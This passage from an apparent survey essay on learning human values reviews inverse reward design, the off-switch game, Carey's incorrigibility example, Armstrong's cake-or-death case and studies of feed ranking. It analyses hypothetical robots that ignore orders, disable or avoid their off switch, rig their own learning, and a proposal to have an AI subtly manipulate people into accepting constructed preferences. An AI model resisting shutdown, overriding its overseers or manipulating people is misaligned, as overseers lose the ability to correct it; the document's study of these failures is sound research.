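Experiments with gold models can hide this difficulty, because a gold model produces a judgment on any input. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was trained on votes on stories that people had posted on Reddit, and it agreed with the voters on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. The researchers later had a different model compare the best stories from writers trained by quick judges and by reasoning judges. It chose those from the quick judges' writers in 42 of 80 comparisons. That is close to an even split, so it doesn't settle whether the gold judge was right to favour them. In one of the groups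 of stories that the gold judge had rated most highly, 94% began with the same line. A human reader would have noticed this after two or three stories, but the 79% agreement was measured on stories that people had written, so it didn't reveal the problem.

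## Does it help if the agent doubts the learned values?

Researchers' main reply to the failures described so far is to make the agent doubt the learned values. The procedure P then assigns a probability to each of many possible reward functions, and the agent takes all of them into account when it plans. The kitchen robot that cooked the revolting stew every night trusted its scores completely. A more cautious robot would treat them as evidence of what its owner likes. It could notice that she had never rated anything like this stew, and then cook something else or ask her first.

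### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply this idea to reward functions that people write by hand. They argue that such a function should "merely be an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She forgets about lava, so a robot that takes her function literally will drive through it if that is the shortest route.

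Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose a function that works well in the environment she had in mind. If w stands for the weights she really intends and w̃ for the weights she writes down, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · the reward, by w, that a robot following w̃ would expect in the training environment)

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to the choice of a reward function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w, given the w̃ that Alice wrote. Her training environment contained no lava, so her function would have worked equally well there whether she hates lava or loves it. Her function therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, and its beliefs about lava stay as they were in its *prior*, the probabilities it started with.

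Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across that square would save 4 points. The average value of the lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst of the reward weights it treats as plausible. The shortcut then scores −6, and the robot goes round the lava.

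"Inverse Reward Design" (2017) tested this on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava in fewer runs than robots that followed the written reward function literally, and in the easier versions they avoided it reliably. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

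The same caution makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions, and the coffee-carrying arm of Merker and colleagues now does something similar when it asks about features that its demonstrations covered badly. A cautious robot also needs a baseline for comparing its options, because a reward is high or low only relative to an alternative. If the baseline is staying where it is, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure, and if the baseline is its behaviour in training, it tends to repeat that behaviour. The training baseline worked best on these maps, but the researchers thought the right one would depend on the situation.

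The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants, and doubting the weights would not help.

### Letting the person decide

A robot can also reduce its doubt by working with the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a two-player game. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive her reward. The robot's goal is always to get her what she wants, so when it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get her some and doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

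Because both players gain when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach it. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot knows that the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to 1, but has no idea what either value is. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her (our figure). If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two paperclips. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips, guess that they are worth about 0.75 each, and make 90, for a total value of 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 50.

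*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler game to explain why such a robot would let people switch it off. Much as in Benavoli and colleagues' game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the kitchen robot is considering whether to empty the fridge. Emptying it is worth 10 if the owner would be glad to have it clean, and −20 if she was saving the leftovers. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

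| Probability that she would be glad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never makes mistakes | Value of waiting if she decides wrongly 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.35 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If she never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as acting in every row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general, and show that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Waiting helps because she stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her.

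The robot's doubt matters only because the robot can learn from the human's decision whether to switch it off. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to preserve it. More generally, an agent that can't learn any more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average of the possible reward functions was correct.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that Nature draws the action's value at random and only the person sees the result. This makes explicit the assumption that the action has a definite value to her and that she knows it. If the owner isn't sure whether she wants the leftovers, or would answer differently after lunch, there may be no such value for her to see.

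Designers also can't simply maximize the robot's doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies is less useful to people, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When the doubt runs out

In the last column of the table, the robot stops waiting between 90% and 99%, at about 97.4%, or odds of 38 to 1. Above that, it expects her to do more harm by wrongly stopping it than good by rightly stopping it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to nursery and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The car's confidence is justified, but the same argument also applies to a robot that is confident and wrong.

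A robot can become confident quickly. The woman in the earlier example wants to give up smoking but smokes on eight evenings out of ten. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on two possibilities: a cigarette is worth 1.39 more to her than abstaining, or 1.39 less. By the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she would smoke on 80% of evenings in the first case and 20% in the second. Each evening she smokes therefore multiplies the odds that she wants to smoke by four, and each evening she abstains divides them by four. After ten evenings, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. If she then tells the robot to throw her cigarettes away, and it gives this order the same weight as one evening's behaviour, the odds fall only to 1,024 to 1.

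*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that this loss of obedience is to be expected in a robot that learns successfully. As the robot's estimate of a person's preferences approaches the truth, it comes to obey her only when her order is the best one. If its model of her is right, she benefits, because a robot that ignores her mistaken orders can do better for her than one that always obeys.

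Doubt can also fail to protect the off switch when the robot has learned little. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources may have a reason to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose a vacuum cleaner has three settings, and each step up cleans both better and faster. The owner always orders the middle one because the highest is too loud. Her robot's model leaves out noise and scores each setting by a weighted sum of cleanliness and speed. If the steps are equal, either the highest or the lowest setting scores best whatever the weights, so the robot will treat her order as a mistake however many times she repeats it.

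In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked features that people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and people were sometimes better off with a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had unnecessary features obeyed more than they needed to, but still learned to do better than one that always obeyed. So it is safer to include too many features in a robot's model of what people want than too few.

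The researchers also suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders without question and checks how many its model could explain as a best choice. If it can't explain many of them, as with the middle setting, it should keep obeying. In a simulation with ten such orders, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when no features were missing.

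*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that makes the person's orders useless. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the robot thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is still uncertain and could learn from the person which case it is in, but the risky option looks better to it in both cases, so nothing she tells it can change its choice. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it values shutting down at 0. She loses 50 in 5% of games, which is enough to make her lose on average whatever she does.

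Programmers could instead force the robot to shut down on command. The human then expects to gain 0.9 per game by ordering the safe option and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. If programmers offer a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot will shut itself down. They could try to make the robot indifferent by giving it the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected to get by continuing. But then even a small benefit can decide what the robot does. For example, it will avoid the button if it can use the button's parts for something slightly useful.

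Carey chose these numbers to show that the failure is possible, so they are little evidence of how common it is. More generally, the theorems about deferring assume the robot's probabilities are right. To be safe against every error, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over so many possibilities is impractical. A shutdown mechanism is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so Carey prefers one that depends on a small, verified piece of code.

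Doubt about the state of the world is no substitute for doubt about the learned values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that are unsure which state they are in and maximise expected reward. In its set-up, shutting down earns 0 forever, while tampering replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the agent could normally earn. Being unsure about the state gives the agent no reason to prefer shutting down.

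### Cake or death

Doubt can even give an agent a reason to avoid learning. In Armstrong's *Cake, or death!*, an agent thinks two goals are equally likely to be right. One gives it a point for every cake it provides, and the other gives it a point for every death it causes. It can provide one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer which goal is right, and asking doesn't lower its score.

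A naive agent judges all its future actions by its current half-and-half goal. If it doesn't ask, it will provide three deaths, which it values at 1.5. If it asks, half the time the answer will be "cake" and it will bake a cake, which it currently values at 0.5. The other half of the time, it will provide three deaths, valued at 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking, so it doesn't ask.

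A better agent values each outcome by whichever goal the answer shows to be right. If it asks, it will provide either a cake worth 1 or three deaths worth 3, for an average of 2. If it provides three deaths without asking, it expects only 1.5, because its goal is split evenly between cake and death. So it asks. But suppose it works out beforehand that the programmer will say "cake". Asking will now lead to a single cake, worth 1, while three deaths without asking are still worth 1.5. So it doesn't ask and provides three deaths, although it already knows the programmer would have said "cake".

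This agent changes its goal when it hears the programmer's answer, but not when it predicts that answer. Armstrong's remedy is to make the process unriggable, so that an agent that was sure the programmer would say "cake" would already be sure that cake was right, and would value three deaths at 0.

The remedy prevents the agent from choosing its goal, but somebody still has to decide what counts as evidence for each goal. In *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent can ask any of 100 people called Harry, who would all say "cake", or one Gertrude, who would say "death". To keep the agent's choice of whom to ask from affecting its goal, its designers need to decide in advance how much Gertrude's opinion counts.

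### How a prior can hide a definition

Rohin Shah argued that a robot playing the cooperative game well would not rig its own learning. The game has a fixed reward that the robot doesn't know, and its beliefs about that reward follow the laws of probability. Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a prior and an update rule can seem harmless and still contain all the difficult choices.

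If a man keeps going back to a restaurant for the Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to his friends, he probably likes it. His visits are much weaker evidence of that if the owner is a mobster he owes money to. A robot needs what Armstrong calls bridging assumptions to tell the two cases apart. These are the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong showed are unavoidable, and here they are part of the update rule.

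A fixed reward function can still encourage manipulation, as the goal of counting smiles did. Another example is "cake is good if the person says 'cake', and death is good if the person says 'death'". Designers can't simply ban functions of this form, because many ordinary wants have the same form. Food is good for people when they are hungry, and an operation is acceptable if the patient consents.

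Armstrong's harder case is a person who would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but would say yes if asked after being forced to take it. The cooperative game assumes that people know their own reward function and are trying to communicate it. Both answers fit a reward function in which heroin is bad for this person if the robot asks first and good if it forces the drug on them first. If the robot accepts this explanation, its best policy may be to force the drug on them, even though it has seen all the evidence and hasn't deceived itself or anyone else.

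The robot could avoid this by ignoring everything people say after it has changed their tastes, but then it would also have to ignore someone who came to love strawberries after gentle persuasion. As with Bob's conspiracy theories and the boy's piano lessons, somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable, and here that judgement is part of the update rule.

One reply is that the cooperative game lets people object in advance, for instance by saying "don't give me heroin". Armstrong agrees that this makes the game slightly safer than inferring rewards from behaviour alone. But a very capable agent could predict when people would object, and it would still need a rule for turning those predictions into a reward function.

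Shah answered that he had never claimed such games were automatically safe, only that an agent with the best policy for its prior wouldn't rig its learning. He agreed that a bad prior or update rule could still cause harm. He also wrote that these games "don't even come close to addressing" the challenge of people who acquire new preferences. The two largely agreed in the end, which leaves the cooperative game with a narrower guarantee than its name might suggest.

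### Keeping several readings of a concept

All these methods need a prior over possible rewards before the agent starts. Armstrong's later work tries instead to generate the possibilities when they become relevant. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to situations where its old features no longer go together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview, he gives the example of temperature. The word once covered both how hot something feels and what we now measure in physics. These turned out to be different, and each is a reasonable successor to the old idea.

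Aligned AI, where Armstrong was then working, built a test for this and describes it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. An image classifier is trained on photographs of smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". It is then shown an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" written across it. The training pictures can't show whether it should recognise emotions or read text. An ordinary classifier will probably follow the text, which is easier to detect. The test requires a program to use some extra pictures, given without answers, to produce two classifiers, one for each interpretation. A person can then choose between them by answering a question about a single mismatched picture.

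The task is harder when mismatched pictures are rare. Aligned AI's best result, with 10% of the extra pictures mismatched, was 92.5% accuracy. Its average for proportions from 0 to 30% was 90.3%. A program can reach 75% by behaving mostly at random, so these are useful gains, though on a very simple task. An existing method, DivDis, tended to work best when about half the pictures were mismatched.

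Related methods also keep several hypotheses. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) explains that these methods look for different hypotheses that all fit the training data, in the hope that one will work on new data. The method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains classifiers to disagree with each other, and can find a useful feature even when a misleading one matches the right answer in every training example.

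These methods address the problem in the data-coverage theorems, that a learned function can be right about every case in the data and wrong about the next. But someone has to decide which readings are worth keeping. In the interview, Armstrong says that keeping only two readings for the labelled faces is "a human judgment". He describes an even simpler task, with pictures of either two zeros or two 1s, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could equally well use the left half of the top zero or any of hundreds of other fragments. He says the new pictures determine which features matter. If the program encounters a zero above a 1, it has to separate top from bottom. So a program may not need to separate two readings until it encounters, or at least predicts, a case where they differ.

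The next step is to choose between the readings, which is easy in the faces example because the person knows whether she wanted a classifier for emotions or for text. Armstrong's example of a successful moral extrapolation is going from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He acknowledges that this seems to contradict what the phrase's writers intended. If so, asking them might have produced the wrong answer by today's standards, and calling the later reading a success is a further value judgement.

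In 2026, the essay *Value generalisation 2* proposed continuing this line of work by giving AI systems an explicit method for extending values to new situations. It argues that a system can check its beliefs about the world against the world but has no similar check for its values, and that it must notice when a description doesn't fit the case. The essay tests this on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a variant of the story of Diogenes, who is supposed to have mocked Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. In the variant, Diogenes is gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he is too stupid to be human. The model recognised the allusion, but still concluded that the fellow was human and didn't consider that he might be the chicken.

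One prompt to one model is weak evidence of a general defect, and a commenter objected that a person at the scene would have learned far more by looking than the model could from a few words. But an agent that keeps several readings of "human" gains nothing from them if it doesn't notice that a case is doubtful. The essay doesn't offer a working method for this, and its author concedes that a successful one would probably make AI systems more capable in general as well as better at extending values.

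### Which failures doubt can fix

Doubt helps most with confident mistakes about things the evidence never covered, such as the lava. A suitably cautious agent can avoid these mistakes if its prior includes something close to the right reward and it recognises that the case is new. An agent whose doubt follows the rules of probability also has no motive to avoid asking about cake.

Doubt only delays the point at which an agent overrules people who sometimes make mistakes. Designers could cap the kitchen robot's confidence in anything at 97%, so that it always asks before emptying the fridge. But it would keep asking long after its owner had made her wishes clear, and the cap wouldn't help if its model left out something she wants.

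A robot that doubts the learned values can still fail to learn whether the smoker wants to quit. Suppose the designers add a third possibility, that she wants to quit but gives in on 80% of evenings. As in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, the robot can't distinguish this from a wish to smoke by observing her behaviour. Unless its update rule lets it use other evidence, it will act on the average of the two rewards, weighted by the probabilities that its designers chose before it met her.

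## What happens when different procedures disagree?

A robot that can't tell from a smoker's behaviour whether she wants to quit could ask her, or check whether she later regrets smoking. More ambitiously, it could try to work out what she would decide after reflecting for a long time in good conditions, as *idealised procedures* do. Armstrong sorts the practical methods for finding out someone's values into roughly these four kinds, based on behaviour, statements, emotions such as regret, and idealised reflection.

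In everyday life, the procedures mostly agree. Someone who burns her tongue on hot soup regrets it, says so, waits longer next time, and would approve of waiting if she thought it over. We naturally suppose that all four methods measure the same thing, which is what she wants.

### A town with two kinds of weather

Armstrong compares this to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together there, so measuring any one of them is enough to tell the weather.

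Then one day it rains. The barometer reads low and the sky is grey, as in a snowstorm, but the thermometer reads well above freezing. None of the instruments is broken. Which of them a resident should treat as showing the real weather depends on why she wants to know. If she is choosing a coat, she needs the thermometer, and if she is hanging out washing, she should look at the clouds.

A capable AI would change the conditions people live in, and people would want it to. Armstrong's example is a world without absolute poverty, which would already be far from the conditions in which people learned that choices, statements and regrets tend to agree. If methods based on these gave different results in that world, he thinks it would be a mistake to ask whether to follow regret or statements, because the methods would no longer correlate with each other, let alone with some fundamental measure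 of human values. To choose between them, an AI would need to know which one best matched human values in the new conditions, and that would require someone to define human values.

The analogy doesn't rule out a single quantity behind the four methods, since four clocks can disagree even though there is a right time. People can check a clock against a better one, but nobody has found an equivalent check for values.

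The essay *Goodhart* supposes that there are no true values and that we can only compare inferred values with other inferred values. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. In the usual version for AI, a proxy drifts away from a person's true values. If there are none, the same arguments show how two models of a person diverge under optimization pressure. An AI can also behave badly in a new way, by settling a disagreement between two models of us in a way we don't like. The essay accepts that this is circular, since our opinions about how an AI should model us are among the things the AI has to model.

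### Exceptions on ordinary days

The methods also fail in familiar conditions. Some of the Chicago White Sox tried to lose baseball games in 1919, and a program that assumed players want to win would have attributed their results to bad play. What people say in a courtroom or a political debate is poor evidence of what they want. People also pay to be frightened by horror films, so a robot that treated fear as a sign that something was wrong would switch off a film they wanted to watch.

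Almost everyone finds these cases easy. Armstrong adds to his analogy that if the instruments agreed on weekdays and disagreed at weekends, everyone could ignore the weekend readings. But there is no similarly simple rule for when to ignore a person's statements. People recognise the exceptions by intuition, which is hard to turn into a rule that a program could follow. For example, the rule "Ignore what defendants say in court" would discard the testimony of a defendant who truthfully says that she wants to go home.

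People also disagree about which cases are exceptions. Armstrong mentions economists who deny that mental illness exists. On their view, a man who washes his hands forty times a day has an unusual taste for washing, and a helpful robot should help him do it. Most psychiatrists would call the washing a compulsion and wouldn't want the robot to help with it.

Programmers could patch each exception as they found it, but they may not think of them all, and an AI that has only their list has no guide to the cases they missed. Armstrong hopes that an explicit definition would supply a reason for each patch. For example, if we define a person's wants as something in her own mental model of the world, courtroom statements are unreliable because people have a motive to misreport that model. An AI could then look for the same motive in job interviews, even if nobody had listed interviews as an exception.

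### What people click on and what they ask for

Social media companies have already had to choose between methods. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's users responded to with what they said they wanted. At the time of the study, Twitter ranked posts by predicted behaviour, such as whether a user would reply, repost or linger.

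In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Everyone rated tweets from both sets, so this was an audit of what the ranking selects, not a trial that assigned people to different feeds.

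Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so their behaviour implies that they prefer it. But when asked, they expressed only a very slight preference, rating the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. For political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

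The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the other political side. They made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious but also happier, so we can't tell from readers' emotions which feed was better.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had chosen. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so the new feed might leave people more comfortable in their existing opinions. The researchers contrast this with earlier work on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group.

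The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a real feed might turn out differently. They also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced attacks on the other side. This seems sensible, but the preference for less hostility came from the researchers, because the users' answers had left those tweets tied.

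"Behaviour" also covers more than one method. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Each user's own values were ranked on a psychologist's list of 19, including tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The study then measured how well each user's ranking matched the values in various sets of posts, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

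The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), with no difference between the parties. Other kinds of evidence gave different results.

| Posts compared with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that X's feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

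People seem to repost what they agree with and often reply to what annoys them. Epstein and colleagues suggest that X's feed learns from the replies and shows people more of what annoys them. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it causally. The figures for likes, reposts and replies also come from only 961 actions by 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the feed's match was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and still negative for Democrats (−0.20).

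### Combining the methods

One of Armstrong's readers suggested using several methods together, because each fails in a different way. The reader would rather trust the average of fifty untrained forecasters than one expert, and thought the same might hold for models of what somebody wants.

Averaging works well when errors are independent. Suppose that there is a right answer, that each of n methods typically misses it by σ, and that the errors of any two methods have correlation ρ. The average of the methods then typically misses by

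σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If four methods each have a typical error of 10, their average has a typical error of 5 when the errors are uncorrelated. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average is typically off by 9.6, and averaging a thousand such methods would only reduce that to about 9.5.

In familiar conditions, the methods' errors are probably fairly independent. A White Sox player's conduct on the field misleads an observer for a different reason than a politician's speech does. But when conditions change, the methods can all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose an AI invents a pill that removes regret and gives it to the smoker. Before the pill, her behaviour favoured smoking, but her statements, her regrets and her verdict on reflection were against it. Afterwards she smokes without regret and says that she is happy to. Three of the four methods now favour smoking, and the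 fourth, the idealised procedure, may well agree if it starts from the woman as she is after the pill. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pill alone produced it.

The reader also suggested a kind of moral congress, in which an AI could act only if a large majority of methods and groups approved. This would help by stopping an AI in many cases where the methods disagree, but the reader admitted that it might not allow any actions at all. It also wouldn't stop the AI from arranging a majority first, as the pill does.

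Someone also has to decide how much each method counts. X's ranking already combines signals, and Epstein and colleagues report that it can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In a made-up example, one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while a second, more annoying post has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. With equal weights, the first post scores 0.201 and the second 0.07. With replies weighted 27 times as much as likes, they score 0.227 and 0.59, so the second post ranks higher.

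Armstrong agreed with a reader that several methods are better than one, but asked what would count as a failure. Fifty forecasters can be wrong about an election because the election has a result. The reader answered that an average of confused theories of values will still do better than any one of them, unless we expect to find a single correct and coherent theory. That seems right for a kitchen robot, whose owner can see the results and complain, but it is less reassuring for an AI that is changing what people complain about.

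### Building a definition

Armstrong proposes building a definition of human values and saying openly that it is a construction. He thinks a theory of human values needs a way to define a person's basic preferences, a method for combining them into one utility function or something similar, and a guarantee against terrible outcomes. His research agenda describes how these might work.

The basic units are *partial preferences*, which exist inside a person's mental model and compare situations that differ in one respect. "I'd rather be rich than poor" is one, and so is "I don't want to go down that alley, in case someone mugs me". Armstrong calls counting these features of the mind as preferences a normative assumption, since nothing in the universe compels anyone to do so. The proof that behaviour can't reveal what people want doesn't apply to this approach, which doesn't start from behaviour.

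An AI would use short hypothetical questions to find partial preferences that a person isn't currently thinking about, because long ones could lead her through a chain of argument to a new opinion. Each preference has a weight for how strongly she holds it. Her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences, raise or lower these weights.

Suppose the smoker's preference for a cigarette tonight has a weight of 3, and her preference for being healthy at seventy has a weight of 2. She also wishes she didn't want cigarettes. If that wish has a weight of 2, it reduces the first preference to 1, and health outweighs the cigarette. If the wish has a weight of only 0.5, the cigarette outweighs health by 2.5 to 2. The method can therefore rank the two preferences where her behaviour couldn't, but the ranking depends on how somebody measures a wish and on the rule that such wishes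 subtract from cravings.

Rules for combining preferences are hard to get right. In *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong reports that his first rule, which turned each preference into scores and added them up, didn't work. Suppose someone prefers curry to pizza, pizza to soup, and pizza to salad. If each preference adds half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser, curry ends up with 0.5. Pizza loses once and wins twice, so it also gets 0.5, even though she prefers curry to pizza.

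Armstrong works through a longer case in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, with preferences that partly conflict. The method turns them into a utility function, and the robot's meta-preferences remove some odd results. Then purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat each as partly red and partly blue, or use two spare bins for them. Armstrong writes that the right extension depends on how machine learning happens to generalise, on the designers' default choices, or on the robot's meta-preferences. A robot that notices sharp edges puts a purple object with twenty faces with the red cubes, but another robot might put it with the eggs.

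Armstrong's construction can also give different answers depending on how it is designed. Its advantage over several procedures that happen to agree is that anyone can see where the design choices enter and object to them. For very strange cases, Armstrong would by default give less weight to preferences about extreme situations and count ambiguous situations as slightly bad, so that an AI tends to avoid them.

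That default is part of the protection against terrible outcomes. Another part is to combine some preferences using something close to their minimum instead of their sum. If one future scores 10 for freedom and 0 for friendship, and another scores 4 for each, the first has the higher sum but the second has the higher minimum. Armstrong also relies on the size of the future, because satisfying one more small preference should usually take only a small share of the resources of billions of galaxies. And most people strongly prefer that nobody kills everyone, so the method would include that preference too.

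None of this is a proof, and he doesn't present it as one. He put the chance of reaching safe AI with this method at 10% or more. He most feared that the method would turn out to be a series of patches that ended when he ran out of ideas, which was his complaint about the other methods.

### What critics made of it

Several readers doubted the first step. One pointed out that someone choosing between tea and coffee may have no mental model of the choice until asked. What she then imagines, perhaps a large coffee and a small tea, depends on the wording of the question. As in the press-freedom survey, how the question is asked can affect the answer. Short questions limit the asker's influence, but they don't ensure that the person had a preference before being asked.

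Armstrong gave some support to this himself when he ranked the *Star Wars* films. He was sure which film was best and which was worst, but the rest of the order didn't exist until he worked it out, and he thought it would have been substantially different in another mood. He took this as evidence that preferences have to be constructed. But he also found it hard to say which of his considerations were meta-preferences, a distinction the method needs.

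Another reader wanted more positive conscious experience in the world, and asked how any program could extend that preference to every possible physical system, which would require identifying the conscious ones. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't do this. The same reader worried that the method would build on people's meta-preferences even when those were terrible. The reader also worried about what would happen if moral realism were true and the method made the wrong values permanent. Armstrong replied that he was aiming for an adequate result and didn't think an optimal one existed.

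The most awkward problem is that people may reject the answer. If a machine told someone "these are your real preferences", Armstrong expects that she would almost inevitably say no, partly because a machine had said it. He suggests involving her in the construction and, if we were confident that the result was safe, perhaps having the AI subtly manipulate her into accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI even less. Such manipulation also undermines Armstrong's proposed test of a definition, which is whether people can accept the results, because an AI allowed to adjust people until they accept a definition can make any definition pass.

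### Learning something other than preferences

All the methods so far try to learn what individuals prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this the "preferentist" approach and argues that it is mistaken, because preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values and a utility function assumes that all values can be traded against each other, which may be false.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how common the approach is. The researchers read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% didn't define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. They chose the papers from those citing four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback, so the high figure for preferences isn't surprising. Their judgements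 of whether a paper's idea of values was "thin" or "thick" are less reliable, because pairs of readers agreed only 53% of the time.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) distinguishes thin values, which are bare verdicts such as "good", from thick values such as "honest", which also describe something. For alignment, a thick value comes with a justification for treating it as a norm. Requiring this justification would help on Twitter, where somebody who replies furiously to a post reveals an interest in it but would struggle to justify a norm of showing people whatever makes them furious. Values that result from addiction or manipulation should also be hard to justify as norms.

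If human values are defined as whatever people can justify, a capable AI maximising that definition can help them produce justifications. The smoker might say that she wants to quit so that she can see her grandchildren grow up. With some prompting, she might also say that her evening cigarette on the porch is the one part of the day that belongs to her. Both justifications are thick and reasonable. To act, the AI needs to know which is better, and the theory of thick values doesn't seem to determine this any more than her behaviour did.

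A second replacement is to align each system with norms for its role, agreed among the people it affects. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient and speaking up for the patient, while doctors emphasise accurate diagnosis and treatment. Averaging their preferences would blur two jobs that are meant to differ. A system built for one role also isn't intended to suit every setting. I think this is the strongest replacement, because it keeps an AI mostly in familiar situations, where people can tell when something has gone wrong.

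The process still needs a rule about who takes part. Li warns that groups with weaker institutions may find it harder to work out and express what they want, so the process could increase existing inequalities. An agreement may also reflect which parties could leave the negotiation without losing much. Li reports that some researchers want alignment to run in both directions, with AI adapting to people and people learning to work with AI systems and to spot when to intervene. But if alignment were defined as AI and people fitting each other, the definition would be met even if only the people had adapted.

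Role norms also don't cover every case. A hospital's staff and patients can agree on how an AI should report a test result, but they won't have agreed on what it should do with a treatment nobody has thought of yet. If there is no time to reconvene them, the AI has to guess what they would have agreed to if they had considered the case properly, so it still needs an idealised procedure.

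## Would the verdict of idealised people be a safer definition?

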